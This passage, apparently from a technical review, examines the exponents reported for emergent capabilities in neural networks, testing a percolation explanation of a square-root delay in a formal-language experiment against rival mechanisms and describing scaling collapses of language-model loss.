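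Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, did report an exponent for modular addition, but from a different measurement. They fixed the training fraction at one half and used training time as the control variable. They defined the width as the variation between runs in the time to reach 50% accuracy on unseen sums, relative to the average time. Over seven values of p, this gave ν = 1.40. A separate calculation from the connections inside trained networks gave 1.444, and they describe the collapse with that value as excellent. The agreement between the two calculations is better evidence than the collapse, because the widths predicted by 1.40 and 1.444 would differ by only 5% even over a tenfold range of p. The result does not supply the exponent that Bi and colleagues left unreported, since a window in training time may not narrow at the same rate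 as a window in the amount of data.

### Corrections that fade slowly

A simple formula covers what goes wrong in such fits. Suppose the position or width of a transition is

Q = c × N^a × (1 + k × N^(−ω)),

where the last term, which physicists call a correction to scaling, fades as the size N grows. A constant delay is the case ω = a. The local slope on logarithmic axes is not a but

a − ω × s, where s = k N^(−ω) / (1 + k N^(−ω))

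is the share of Q that comes from the correction. If ω is large, s soon becomes negligible. If ω is small, s hardly changes over the sizes in an experiment, and the slope is wrong by a nearly constant amount. (In bootstrap percolation log L takes the place of N, which makes the fading slower still.)

A collapse does not reveal this, because it compares the curves with one another, not with the limit. Over a narrow range, the bracket in the formula is close to a power of N, so a slightly different exponent compensates for it and the curves still line up. Refitting without the smallest or largest size is a useful check in other cases, but it can miss this too. In the two-term k-SAT illustration, the local value of ν rises only from 1.53 at 50 variables to 1.54 at 250, although its limit is 2.

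Fitting the correction requires a wide range of sizes because it adds two unknowns, k and ω. Bi and colleagues judged that their primes, which span less than a factor of ten, could not determine the correction. A proved scaling law can still allow slow corrections. Altarelli and colleagues quote a theorem for a transition in a relative of k-SAT. Its bound on the remaining error shrinks as n^(−5/26), so halving the bound requires a formula about 37 times as large.

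The same error could affect the formal-language sweep, where even a constant delay could make a linear law look like a square-root law. A theory that predicts an exponent of one half would be easier to test if it also predicted how large the corrections are at these problem sizes.

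## Percolation as an explanation of the exponent one half

Lubana and colleagues explain the exponent of one half by comparing the learning of the descriptive constraints to percolation. They checked this explanation only against the exponent, but the same argument also implies when the transition should occur and how that iteration should change with the number of entities and the number of classes. The implied iteration is far too early, and the implied dependence on entities and classes remains untested.

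### The argument

The explanation uses a graph with a node for every entity on one side, a node for every property on the other, and links only between the two sides (a bipartite graph). The explanation needs five premises.

1. When the network first sees an entity and a property together in a sentence, the graph gains a link between them.
2. The network can infer that an unseen pair is valid if a chain of links connects the two.
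3. The chain can have any length.
4. The number of links grows in proportion to training time.
5. The descriptive type check begins its later climb when a giant cluster forms.

In an example from Lubana and colleagues, the network is trained on the facts that a woman can eat, a student can eat and a student can jump. A chain then runs from "woman" through "eat" and "student" to "jump", so the network can infer that a woman can jump. Such chains connect very few pairs while the graph consists of small clusters, but they connect a sizeable share of all pairs once a giant cluster forms. Training sentences never link an entity to a property of another class, so every cluster stays inside one class.

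### The threshold

Suppose each possible link between E entities and K properties is present with probability p. Follow a link from an entity to a property. That property has links to about pE other entities, and each of those has links to about pK other properties. Going across and back therefore leads, on average, to p²EK new properties. If this number is below 1, the search soon runs out of new nodes and the cluster stays small. If it is above 1, each round tends to reach more nodes than the last. The threshold lies where one round leads to exactly one new node on average:

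p² × E × K = 1, so p = 1/√(EK).

There are EK possible links, so the number present at the threshold is p × EK = √(EK). If the number of entities is fixed, the number of links at the threshold grows as the square root of the number of properties. If links also accumulate at a steady rate, the time of the transition grows the same way.

*Random Oxford Graphs* (Blasiak and Durrett, 2018) gives the same condition and applies it to chromosomes. A chromosome of one species is linked to a chromosome of another if parts of the two correspond. For humans and a colobine monkey, the average number of new nodes per round is 0.3, and no cluster has more than six chromosomes. For humans and dogs, the average is 4.2, and all the chromosomes except three isolated pairs are in one cluster.

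The mathematics is sound. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* (Newman, Strogatz and Watts, 2001) derives a general version of the condition, using a non-rigorous argument that assumes small clusters contain no closed loops. *Giant Component in Random Multipartite Graphs with Given Degree Sequences* (2013) proves a theorem that reduces to this condition when the graph has two sides.

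The formal language differs from this simple graph in two ways, but neither moves the threshold. First, it has C separate classes, each with E/C entities and K/C properties. One class needs √(EK)/C links, so all C classes together need √(EK). Second, each entity appears with only 15% of its class's properties. This reduces the number of possible links but raises the share that must be present by the same factor. For the standard language, with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the simple formula gives about 4,025 links. The more exact formula in Lubana and colleagues, which accounts for the number of possible links at each node, gives about 4,055.

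Because there are 20 times as many properties as entities, the growing cluster takes in a larger share of the entities than of the properties. At the threshold, an entity has about 4.5 links on average and a property has only 0.22, so about 80% of the properties have not yet appeared in any descriptive sentence. With twice as many links, the giant cluster in each class holds about 96% of the entities but only 35% of the properties.

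### Which premises have support

The fourth premise, that links accumulate in proportion to training time, is very nearly true around the threshold, because every batch contains new sentences and fewer than 1% of them repeat an earlier pair. It becomes less accurate later in training. By iteration 10,000, about 73% of the 243,000 pairs that occur in training have already appeared, so many descriptive sentences no longer add a link.

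In their percolation model, Lubana and colleagues assume that a single appearance in a sentence is enough to link a pair and make it known. But their estimate of what memory alone could achieve uses a different threshold, requiring a pair to appear at least four times.

Inference to unseen pairs is better supported. The network's likelihoods for these pairs show that it generalises within classes, but not that it does so through chains of links. A direct test would compare unseen pairs already connected by a chain with those not yet connected. Lubana and colleagues plotted how the table of seen pairs fills up during training, so they had the data to build the graph at any iteration.

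They also assume that chains can be any length, and say that the match with percolation is exact only for unlimited inference steps. This is a demanding assumption for a two-layer network, though repeated training might build up long chains gradually. It is most demanding at the threshold. With 10% more links than the threshold requires, each round reaches only 1.21 times as many nodes as the one before, so connecting two distant nodes takes many rounds. With twice the threshold number of links, each round reaches four times as many.

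Limiting the number of steps changes the exponent. Suppose the network can use only one intermediate entity, as in the example of the woman and the student. From a given entity, such chains lead to about pK × pE × pK properties. They reach most of the K properties when p³EK is about 1, which takes (EK)^(2/3) links. With n intermediate entities, the number of links needed grows as

(EK)^((n + 1)/(2n + 1)).

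The exponent is 1 if the network can only memorize pairs, 2/3 with one intermediate entity, and 3/5 with two, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of intermediate entities grows. Lubana and colleagues estimate how many nodes can be reached in a limited number of steps, but do not derive these exponents. Between the smallest and largest languages in their sweep, exponents of 1/2 and 2/3 give delays that differ by only 17%, which is easy to miss when comparing plots by eye. With a fixed number of steps, there is also no true threshold, because the share of reachable pairs rises smoothly as links accumulate.

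The only evidence for the last premise, that the type check starts to climb when the giant cluster forms, is the exponent. Lubana and colleagues propose it as a hypothesis and describe the match with their results as qualitative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the much stronger claim that a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. The formal-language experiment does not support this stronger claim, because nobody has observed the graph inside the network.

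### A threshold at iteration 126

Lubana and colleagues claim only that the transition time is proportional to √(EK). But the premises also determine the prefactor, because they specify how many links each batch adds. The calculations below use figures from their paper but do not appear in it.

They estimate that a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, which is 32 in a batch of 128. Each one adds a link, so the network reaches the percolation threshold of 4,025 links after about 126 iterations. The third phase starts at around 10,000 iterations, about 80 times as many. The error curves bend as the type checks improve, but even the earliest of these bends comes at about 1,000 iterations, eight times as many as it takes to reach the threshold.

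The estimate of 32 descriptions per batch is probably too low. Because some verb phrases split into two, the grammar's rules produce two thirds of a description per sentence on average, or about 85 per batch, which puts the threshold at iteration 47. The calculations below still use 32 because it is more favorable to the percolation account.

A simple model could be wrong by a factor of two or three without much harm, but a factor of 80 is more serious because the graph at iteration 10,000 is far past its threshold. By then it has about 178,000 links, 44 times as many as a giant cluster requires. Blasiak and Durrett quote a result that a random bipartite graph with M nodes on its larger side and N on its smaller side needs about M × log(M + N) links to become fully connected, with every node in one cluster. For a class with 1,800 properties and 90 entities, that is about 13,600 links, or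 136,000 for all ten classes. Allowing for repeated pairs, training reaches that number at about iteration 6,200. If the network could follow chains of any length, it could therefore have inferred every valid pair thousands of iterations before the third phase began.

The predicted height of the curve is also wrong. At iteration 1,000, the giant clusters already contain nearly all the entities and about 80% of the properties, yet the score on the descriptive type check is only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing.

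Full connection occurs much closer to the observed time than the formation of the giant cluster does. But the number of links it requires grows slightly faster than the number of properties. Over the range of the sweep, a power-law fit to the time of full connection would give an exponent of about 1.2.

### Requiring several sightings

An obvious fix is to require R sightings, rather than one, before a pair becomes a link. This version also assumes that all training pairs are equally likely to appear in a descriptive sentence, that appearances are independent, that the network forgets nothing, and that R is the same in every language.

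Let P be the number of pairs that occur in training and m the average number of sightings per pair. While m is small, the chance that a given pair has had R sightings is about m^R / R!. The giant cluster forms when

P × m^R / R! = √(EK).

P is proportional to K, so m^R has to shrink in proportion to 1/√K, and m in proportion to K^(−1/(2R)). The total number of sightings is P × m. The transition time therefore grows as

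K^(1 − 1/(2R)).

For R = 1 this is the square root, and for R = 4 the exponent is 7/8. In the actual languages m is not very small, so the next table uses the exact (Poisson) probability of at least R sightings. The last column gives the exponent that a power-law fit over the range from 14,800 to 38,800 properties would produce.

| Sightings needed | Transition in the standard language | Exponent for very large languages | Exponent over the sweep |
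|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 iterations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1,470 iterations | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 4,010 iterations | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 7,280 iterations | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 11,050 iterations | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Four or five sightings put the transition at about the right time, but they don't give an exponent of one half. With four, the transition in the largest language comes 2.26 times as late as in the smallest, whereas a square-root law gives 1.62. That ratio implies an exponent of about 0.85, which would look closer to 1 than to one half on a collapse plot. Among the measures of free generation, only average probability with a rescaled vertical axis is compatible with an exponent that high. The timing is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the batch size. With 85 descriptions per batch instead of 32, four sightings would put the transition at about iteration 2,700.

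The exponent rises because repeated sightings are rare at first. In a larger language, the same number of sentences is spread over more pairs, so each pair takes longer to appear four times. When the graph reaches its threshold in the standard language, pairs have been seen about once on average, and only 1.7% have been seen four times.

The memory estimate in Lubana and colleagues instead divides the total number of sightings by four, which implies that a third of the training pairs are known by iteration 10,000. But if sightings are random, only about 4.5% of the pairs have appeared four times by then. Dividing by four is reasonable if the network has a one-in-four chance of retaining a pair each time the pair appears. The first links then appear at a steady but slower rate, and the exponent stays at one half. Reaching the threshold takes 4 × 4,025 = 16,100 sightings, or about 500 iterations,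 so the predicted transition is still 20 times too early.

The gap would close if the network retained a pair only once in 80 sightings. The giant cluster would then form at about iteration 10,000, and the exponent would still be one half. This is the simplest way to save the percolation account, but a freely chosen retention rate can match any transition time. The match would be evidence for percolation only if someone measured the rate separately, for instance by testing how well the network recalls particular pairs early in training. Lubana and colleagues also suggest that a few observations may be enough to learn a pair, which would be hard to reconcile with a rate of 1 in 80.

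### Counting links only after the grammar

Defenders of the percolation account could reply that early sightings don't count. At iteration 126 the network has only just begun to produce grammatical sentences. It may not yet distinguish the word for the entity from the word for the property, and if so, it can hardly record a link between them.

Suppose, then, that links start to accumulate at iteration 1,000, when grammaticality reaches its maximum. If one sighting is enough to form a link, the transition comes at about iteration 1,126, which is still early. Because the first 1,000 iterations are the same for every language, the transition moves only from 1,114 in the smallest language to 1,185 in the largest, and the fitted exponent would be about 0.06. If each sighting has a one-in-four chance of being retained, the transition comes at about 1,500 and the exponent is 0.18. If it takes four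 sightings of the same pair to form a link, the transition comes at about 8,300, which is close to the observed time, but the exponent is 0.76.

A longer delay can produce both numbers. If links started to count only at iteration 5,000 and each needed four sightings, the transition would come at about 12,300 and the fitted exponent would be 0.55. Such a delay is possible. According to Lubana and colleagues, the network's attention patterns for relative sentences settle at around 5,000 iterations, although the relative type check is already almost perfect much earlier. But the exponent would then be near one half only because of the range of sizes tested. The same formula gives a slope that climbs towards 7/8 in larger languages, so a wider sweep would reveal the increase.

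### More entities, fewer classes

The law √(EK) depends on the number of entities and the number of properties in the same way. Doubling the number of entities from 900 to 1,800, with the number of properties fixed, should delay the transition by a factor of √2, or 1.41. The number of classes cancels out of the threshold, so reducing it from ten to two should not move the transition.

These two comparisons can also distinguish between versions of the account. For example, with R sightings per link, the number of classes no longer cancels, because larger classes contain more valid pairs and the same number of sentences therefore gives fewer sightings per pair.

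| Version of the account | Transition in the standard language | Exponent over the sweep | Delay with 1,800 entities | Delay with 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sighting, chains of any length | 126 iterations | 0.50 | 1.41 times | none |
| One-in-four retention, chains of any length | 500 iterations | 0.50 | 1.41 times | none |
| One sighting, one intermediate entity | 1,000 iterations | 0.65 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
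| Four sightings, chains of any length | 7,300 iterations | 0.85 | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |

Lubana and colleagues trained networks in both altered settings but did not report either comparison. The exponent for the descriptive type check is one half in every setting, so the dependence on K keeps its form when E or C changes, but the prefactor could have changed by any amount. The law's dependence on the number of entities is therefore untested. A mechanism that depends only on the number of properties would give the same exponent, but extra entities would not delay emergence.

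The bends in the error curves cannot supply the missing evidence, because they give the same range for all three settings, 1,000 to 7,000 iterations, which is too wide to reveal a factor of 1.41.

The comparison needs no new training, because Lubana and colleagues plotted the type checks for 18,000 properties in every setting. Someone with the underlying data could use one rule to find when the later climb starts and compare the three times. The comparison of entities is the cleaner of the two, because with two classes, a network that picks properties at random is already right half the time. That leaves less room for the type check to rise, and Lubana and colleagues note that the pattern is less prominent in that setting.

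## Other mechanisms with the same exponents, and how to tell them apart

Counting coincidences, detecting hidden groups, averaging out sampling noise or optimising slowly can each produce a delay that grows as the square root of the number of properties, without a giant cluster. Two of these also share percolation's dependence on the number of entities, so the unreported comparison between 900 and 1,800 entities could not identify the mechanism by itself.

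### Coincidences

If two descriptive sentences give different entities the same property, that is a sign that the entities belong to the same class. In an appendix, Lubana and colleagues suggest that the network learns the classes from such shared properties.

After m descriptions there are about m²/2 pairs of descriptions, and the two descriptions in a pair have the same property with a probability of about 1/K. The expected number of coincidences is therefore

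m² / (2K),

which reaches 1 when m = √(2K). The same calculation explains why 23 people are enough for an even chance that two of them share a birthday. With 18,000 properties, the first coincidence comes after about 190 descriptions, or six iterations at 32 descriptions per batch. The number of entities does not enter the formula.

The network would learn very little from one coincidence. But the exponent stays at one half for any fixed number of coincidences, and also if that number depends on the number of entities.

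| What the network needs | Descriptions required | Time in the standard language | Delay with 1,800 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coincidence | √(2K) | 6 iterations | none |
| E/2 coincidences | √(EK) | 126 iterations | 1.41 times |
| An average of one coincidence for each pair of entities in a class | E × √(K/C) | 1,190 iterations | 2 times |

The middle row is the percolation threshold. If each coincidence counts as a link between two entities, a giant cluster forms once E entities have about E/2 links, as in Erdős and Rényi's random graphs. Percolation is thus one of several ways of counting coincidences, all with the same exponent for K. The exponent would be different if the network needed three descriptions with the same property. The expected number of such triples among m descriptions is about m³/(6K²), so the first one appears after a number of descriptions proportional to K^(2/3).

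All three times in the table are too early. By iteration 10,000, two entities in the same class have had about 70 coincidences on average, counting repeats. Requiring 70 coincidences would match the observed time and keep the exponent at one half. However, these coincidences involve only about 22 different properties, and if the network needs 22 different ones, the exponent over the sweep drops to about 0.1. The exponent drops because two entities share only 33 properties in the smallest language, compared with 87 in the largest, so finding 22 takes relatively long in the smallest.

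### Detecting hidden groups

A learner could also look for the classes statistically, by comparing how often links fall within and between possible groups. Florescu and Perkins (2015), in *Spectral Thresholds in the Bipartite Stochastic Block Model*, proved when this can work. Their random graph has n₁ nodes on one side and n₂ on the other, and each node belongs at random to one of two groups. Two nodes on opposite sides are linked with probability δp if they belong to the same group and (2 − δ)p if they do not. An efficient algorithm can do better than guessing at the groups on the smaller side if p is above

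1 / ((δ − 1)² × √(n₁n₂)),

and no algorithm can do so if p is at or below this value. The positive result requires n₂ to be much larger than n₁.

The square-root scaling is the same as in percolation. Lubana and colleagues note this, and expect the network to start telling classes apart beyond the threshold. We therefore cannot tell from an exponent of one half whether the network follows chains of links or detects groups.

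The prefactor might distinguish the two thresholds. If links never cross between groups, δ is 2 and the thresholds coincide. If links within a group are three times as likely as links between groups, the detection threshold is four times as high. An 80-fold delay, roughly the gap between the percolation threshold and the third phase, would require links within a group to be only 1.25 times as likely. The formal language has no descriptions that cross classes, so such a weak contrast could only come from the network's errors, such as attaching a property to the wrong entity in a long sentence. In the two-group model, about 89% of the links would have to be random. That seems like a lot, but errors of this kind delay the transition without changing the exponent, whereas a requirement for repeated sightings changes it.

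The exponent also depends on the learning method, even on the same data. Florescu and Perkins use an algorithm that joins two nodes on the smaller side if both link to the same node on the larger side and that node has no other links. A more common method, singular value decomposition, extracts the strongest patterns from the table of links. Up to a logarithmic factor, it needs on the order of n₁^(1/3) × n₂^(2/3) links, so its exponent for the larger side is 2/3. With fewer links, the strongest patterns concentrate on a small share of the nodes and carry no information about the groups. This happens because of the diagonal of a matrix that counts shared neighbours. Setting this diagonal to zero brings the exponent back to one half, again up to a logarithmic factor. A transformer trained by gradient descent need not match the better method's exponent.

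### A weak signal against sampling noise

An average over P examples has a random error of about 1/√P. A correlation of strength s stands out once it exceeds this error, which takes about 1/s² examples. If the correlation weakens with problem size as K^(−b), the number of examples required grows as

K^(2b).

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to ordinary text. Correlations between tokens weaken as a power of the distance between them, so a network needs more data to use tokens farther back. In this form of the argument, an exponent of one half corresponds to b = 1/4.

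The formal language is less simple because its sweep enlarges the vocabulary, which Cagnetta and colleagues keep fixed, and this changes the noise too. The frequency of a particular entity-property pair falls as 1/K. As the pair becomes rarer, the random error in its frequency also falls, as 1/√K, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls only as 1/√K. The pair therefore stands out after a number of examples proportional to K, which is an exponent of 1. The exponent would be 2 if the noise stayed constant.

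An exponent of one half would require the signal-to-noise ratio to fall as K^(−1/4). Lubana and colleagues did not measure any correlation that behaves like this. With b left free, the argument can fit any exponent, so it explains a result only if someone first measures b in the data.

### Optimisation time

In the accounts so far, the network learns late because it has seen too few examples, but a network can also learn slowly when data are unlimited. The simplified model of Zucchet and colleagues averages over all examples, so it has no sampling noise and no graph that could percolate, yet its plateau lengthens with the square root of the number of dimensions.

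Let w be the network's progress on what to do with the relevant item, and h the extra attention it gives to that item. For sequences of length L with d dimensions per item, the two start at zero and initially follow

dw/dt = λ(1 + h) and dh/dt = λw, where λ = 1/(L√d).

Attention starts evenly spread over the L items, which gives λ its factor of 1/L, and the learning signal for the weights contributes the factor 1/√d. The solution is w = sinh(λt), so time enters only as λt, and each stage of early growth comes at a time proportional to L√d. The logarithm in the full formula appears because w and h have to grow by a large factor before the error falls visibly.

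Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, derive a similar timescale for many kinds of network layer, provided that training starts from very small weights. In the cases they can solve with independent features, the strength z of a feature follows

dz/dt = z × (r − Cz),

where r is the growth rate and C is a constant that stops the growth. (It is not the number of classes.) The feature grows exponentially from its small initial value and levels off at r/C. If it starts at a fraction ε of that level, it reaches half of it after about

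(1/r) × ln(1/ε).

If r falls as K^(−a), the delay therefore grows as K^a.

| Growth rate per step | Starting fraction | Half of final strength | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one millionth | 1,380 steps | 440 steps |
| 0.005 | one millionth | 2,760 steps | 880 steps |
| 0.01 | one million-millionth | 2,760 steps | 440 steps |

The second row shows a task four times as large, if a is one half. The position and width of the rise both double, so these curves would collapse along their whole length. Smaller initial weights, as in the third row, delay the rise without lengthening it.

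A simple model of the formal language gives an even closer match to percolation. Suppose the network stores one number u for each entity of a class and one number v for each property of that class, and scores a pair by their product. A given entity appears in one description out of E, and a given property in one out of K. While both numbers are small, plain gradient descent therefore gives

du/dt = v/E and dv/dt = u/K.

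Together they grow at a rate of 1/√(EK), so the delay is proportional to √(EK), up to a logarithmic factor. The number of classes cancels out, as it does for percolation. This model has no threshold in the data, but it reproduces the exponent for properties and the predicted 1.41-fold delay with 1,800 entities. Its prefactor depends on the learning rate and the initial weights, so a transition at iteration 10,000 is consistent with the model but doesn't confirm it.

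The square-root law in the simple model is a result about plain gradient descent, and it may not hold for the networks in the experiment, which Lubana and colleagues trained with Adam. Adam adjusts each update to the recent size of the gradient, so a weak gradient does not slow learning in the same way. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with plain gradient descent, the fitted exponents were 1.44 for the number of dimensions and 1.07 for sequence length. With Adam they were 1.31 and 0.57. Keeping the relevant item in a fixed position lowered the exponent for sequence length further, to about 0.3. Ziyin and colleagues found that their approximation tracked Adam well in simulations with small initial weights, but their proofs do not cover Adam.

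### Candidates for three halves

The noise argument gives an exponent of 3/2 if b is 3/4. On its own, this only restates the result, because nobody has identified a correlation in the unscrambling task that weakens at that rate.

An exponent of 3/2 also arises, with firmer theory behind it, in problems where the information lies in triples. One is tensor completion, in which the learner sees a sample of the entries in a three-way table, with n positions along each side, and has to fill in the rest. A few simple patterns generate the whole table. If the learner flattens it into an ordinary table with n rows and n² columns, the square-root law for two-sided problems gives

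√(n × n²) = n^(3/2).

Stephan and Zhu (2023), in *A non-backtracking method for long matrix and tensor completion*, prove that an efficient algorithm can recover partial information about a k-way table from on the order of n^(k/2) entries. The theorem requires the table to consist of a few mutually orthogonal patterns.

Florescu and Perkins obtain the same exponents for an algorithm that finds two hidden groups among n items from random sets of those items. If triples with an even number of members from the first group are more common than other triples, single items and pairs contain no information about the groups, and the algorithm needs on the order of n^(3/2) triples. If only sets of four contain information about the groups, it needs on the order of n² sets.

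Efficient algorithms may be unable to improve on the exponent 3/2. *Noisy Tensor Completion via the Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* connects the difficulty of completing noisy tables to that of proving random 3-SAT formulas unsolvable. *Sum-of-squares meets square loss* (2019) starts from the related problem of distinguishing random sets of equations from structured ones, where each equation has three unknowns. Every known polynomial-time method for this problem needs at least on the order of n^(3/2) equations. If that limit holds for all polynomial-time methods, then none of them, including ordinary network training, can improve on the exponent 3/2 for three-way tables when the data need not fit the simple patterns exactly.

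However, it is hard to see how these theorems would apply to unscrambling. They assume that all three sides of the table grow together, whereas the sweep increases only the number of properties. A short descriptive sentence typically has one entity, one property and an adjective or two. Flattening a table of entities, adjectives and properties gives a requirement proportional to √K, because the other two sides stay fixed. To get an exponent of 3/2, unscrambling would have to depend on relations among three properties, but most short sentences have fewer than three.

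Optimisation is a weaker candidate. Nobody has derived the exponents of 1.31 and 1.44 for the number of dimensions, though they are close to the 1.4 and 1.5 for unscrambling. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent for associative recall is as high as 2.25 because the network has to learn two attention patterns together, each of which adds to the exponent. Lubana and colleagues suggest that unscrambling may also combine several internal parts. If two parts contributed 1/2 and 1, the exponent would be 3/2. This explanation is a guess about the network's internal structure, and testing it would require measuring each part's contribution.

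None of these candidates has been tested on the unscrambling result. The reported shift towards 2 with 1,800 entities counts against any that fixes the exponent at 3/2 regardless of the number of entities. The theorems about triples fix it because the exponent depends on how many items the hidden rule involves, and doubling the number of entities doesn't turn a rule about triples into one about sets of four. In the noise argument, b would have to rise from 3/4 to 1, with no explanation for the increase. The optimisation account is easier to reconcile with the shift because its fitted exponents change with details of the task, but it doesn't predict the shift. This objection would no longer apply if a repeat of the sweep with 1,800 entities gave an exponent of 1.5.

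### Measurements that separate the mechanisms

More measurements of the same curves would do little to distinguish the explanations for an exponent of one half. The explanations differ more in the effects they predict from other changes.

| Mechanism | Delay with twice the entities | What determines the prefactor | Width relative to delay | Steps with twice the batch size; with twice the learning rate | Effect of a few sentences that join two halves of a class |
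|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percolation, chains of any length | 1.41 times | new pairs per step | smaller with more entities | half; unchanged | most pairs across the halves become inferable |
| Fixed number of coincidences | none | number required | constant | half; unchanged | very small |
| Detecting groups | 1.41 times | contrast between groups | smaller with more entities | half; unchanged | very small |
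| Signal against sampling noise | depends on the signal | strength of the correlation | constant | half; roughly unchanged | very small |
| Optimisation time, simple model | 1.41 times | learning rate and initial weights | smaller with smaller initial weights | unchanged; half | very small |

These predictions are for idealised mechanisms. A real network needs both examples and updates, so its response to batch size could fall between the predicted extremes.

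The width of the transition does little to distinguish these accounts in a sweep that varies only the number of properties. In a graph with far more properties than entities, the sharpness of a percolation transition depends mainly on the number of entities, so such a sweep would show hardly any narrowing under any of the accounts.

Batch size and learning rate are easier to vary. If the network is short of examples, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates needed for emergence and leaves the number of examples unchanged. If it is short of updates, the number of updates stays the same and the number of examples doubles. Lubana and colleagues kept the batch size and learning rate fixed, so their curves cannot distinguish the two cases. A few runs with batches of 64 and 256 instead of 128 could distinguish them, and would also show whether a plot against updates can stand in for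 a plot against data.

The last column describes an intervention on connectivity. A researcher would split each class into two halves, each with its own entities and properties, and train the network on descriptions that never pair an entity from one half with a property from the other. The verbs would have to follow the same split, or they could reveal which entities belong together. Once the network generalises within each half, training would continue in two versions. One would include, say, 100 sentences that pair an entity and a property from different halves, and the other would replace these with 100 ordinary sentences.

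If the network can follow chains of any length, a single crossing sentence can connect the giant clusters of the two halves, and the network can then infer nearly all pairs across them. A network limited to one intermediate entity would gain only pairs close to the crossing sentences. Under the other accounts, a hundred sentences among hundreds of thousands barely change the correlations, so the two versions should perform almost equally well.

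The intervention would be stronger evidence than a closer fit to the existing sweep. Adding properties enlarges the vocabulary, makes each property rarer and increases the number of valid pairs. Each account derives the exponent of one half from some combination of these changes, so a better fit would not show which of them delays the transition. The intervention keeps the number of examples the same and changes almost nothing except which entities and properties are connected. The accounts' predictions range from almost no new pairs to almost all of them, so an uncertainty of 0.1 in an exponent would not matter.

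Repetition offers a second test, in which the predictions even have opposite signs. Suppose half of all descriptive sentences come from a small fixed set of pairs. Repeated pairs add no links, so percolation would come about twice as late. In the simplified model of Zucchet and colleagues, repetition speeds learning up. If the relevant item is the same fixed vector with probability p, the plateau is shorter by a factor of

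√(p²d + (1 − p)²),

which is about 8 for d = 256 and p = 0.5. The network quickly learns what to do with the repeated item, which draws its attention to the right place and helps it learn the rest. Simulations of the simplified model followed this formula closely. In full transformers repetition also brought the transition forward, although a power law no longer described by how much. Too much repetition can also make a network learn shortcuts that fail on ordinary data, so the test would have to measure performance on pairs outside the repeated set.

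## Exponents predicted before the curves are collapsed

The exponents for the formal language came from the same curves that percolation was supposed to explain. A collapse is a harder test when the exponent comes from somewhere else, because researchers cannot adjust it to make the curves agree. Cagnetta and colleagues took their exponents from the statistics of ordinary text.

Their problem size is the context length n, the number of preceding tokens a network can use to predict the next one. The control variable is P, the number of tokens in the training data. They measure performance by the loss L_n, which is high when the network gives the actual next token a low probability. The loss falls first and levels off later, so these are not emergence curves. But with a longer context the loss levels off at a larger P, so the bend moves with n much as a transition point does.

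### Two measurements on text

The first measurement is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens in a vocabulary of 8,192, Cagnetta and colleagues counted how often the second appears n places after the first, and subtracted the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. The table's largest singular value, which measures its strongest pattern, falls roughly as n^(−β).

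The second is the conditional entropy H_n, the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens. No predictor that sees only n tokens can have an average loss below H_n. Counting cannot give H_n for long contexts, because there are already 67 million possible pairs of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore trained networks on more and more text. The losses at short context lengths settled at stable values, and these values fell roughly as n^(−γ).

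They used two datasets. TinyStories consists of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent of the overall loss, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, five smallest data sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
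| Measured exponent, all data sizes in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The WikiText values are based on less data. Correlations in WikiText follow two different power laws, so the fit for β uses only six distances, up to 32 tokens. The value of γ comes from only the first three context lengths.

### From the measurements to a scaling form

A correlation that weakens with distance n as n^(−β) should stand out from sampling noise only after about n^(2β) tokens of data. On TinyStories, doubling the distance multiplies the number of tokens needed by 3.4.

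Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a network begins to benefit from the n-th token back at this threshold. The most it can gain from that token is H_(n−1) − H_n. With P tokens of data it has achieved a share f(P/n^(2β)) of the gain, where f rises from 0 to 1 and is the same function for every distance. The loss is then the unavoidable part plus all the gains not yet achieved:

L_n(P) − H_∞ = (H_n − H_∞) + Σ_{k≤n} (H_(k−1) − H_k) × [1 − f(P/k^(2β))].

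H_∞ is the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited context. If H_n − H_∞ is proportional to n^(−γ), the gain from the k-th token is proportional to k^(−γ−1). Now write each k as a fraction of n. A factor n^(−γ) comes out of both terms, and P appears only in the combination P/n^(2β):

L_n(P) − H_∞ = n^(−γ) × ℓ(P/n^(2β)).

This is a collapse that rescales both axes, with a shift exponent of 2β and a vertical exponent of −γ. On TinyStories, if the curve for 4 tokens of context levels off at a million tokens of data, the curve for 16 tokens of context should level off at about 11.5 million, with a loss 0.64 times as high.

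The overall loss follows from the same two exponents. With P tokens of data, the network can use context up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)), so the loss above H_∞ falls as P^(−γ/(2β)). On TinyStories, ten times as much data should cut this excess loss by about 35%.

The derivation also requires the network to use nearby tokens well soon after their correlations become detectable. If the part of each gain that the network has yet to achieve shrinks only as P^(−δ), with δ below γ/(2β), this remaining error dominates and the overall loss falls as P^(−δ) instead. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated δ for the twelve shortest context lengths on TinyStories, and every estimate was above 0.185. They expect shallow networks to fail this requirement.

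### How well the language curves collapse

The networks were mostly GPT-2-style transformers with about 98 million parameters, and up to 600 million on WikiText. Each data size needed its own network, but a single network gives the losses for all context lengths up to its maximum. Cagnetta and colleagues fixed the exponents in advance and judged by eye that the curves fell close to a single curve on both datasets. The collapse became visibly worse when they moved β outside its error range, or γ outside a range somewhat wider than its error range.

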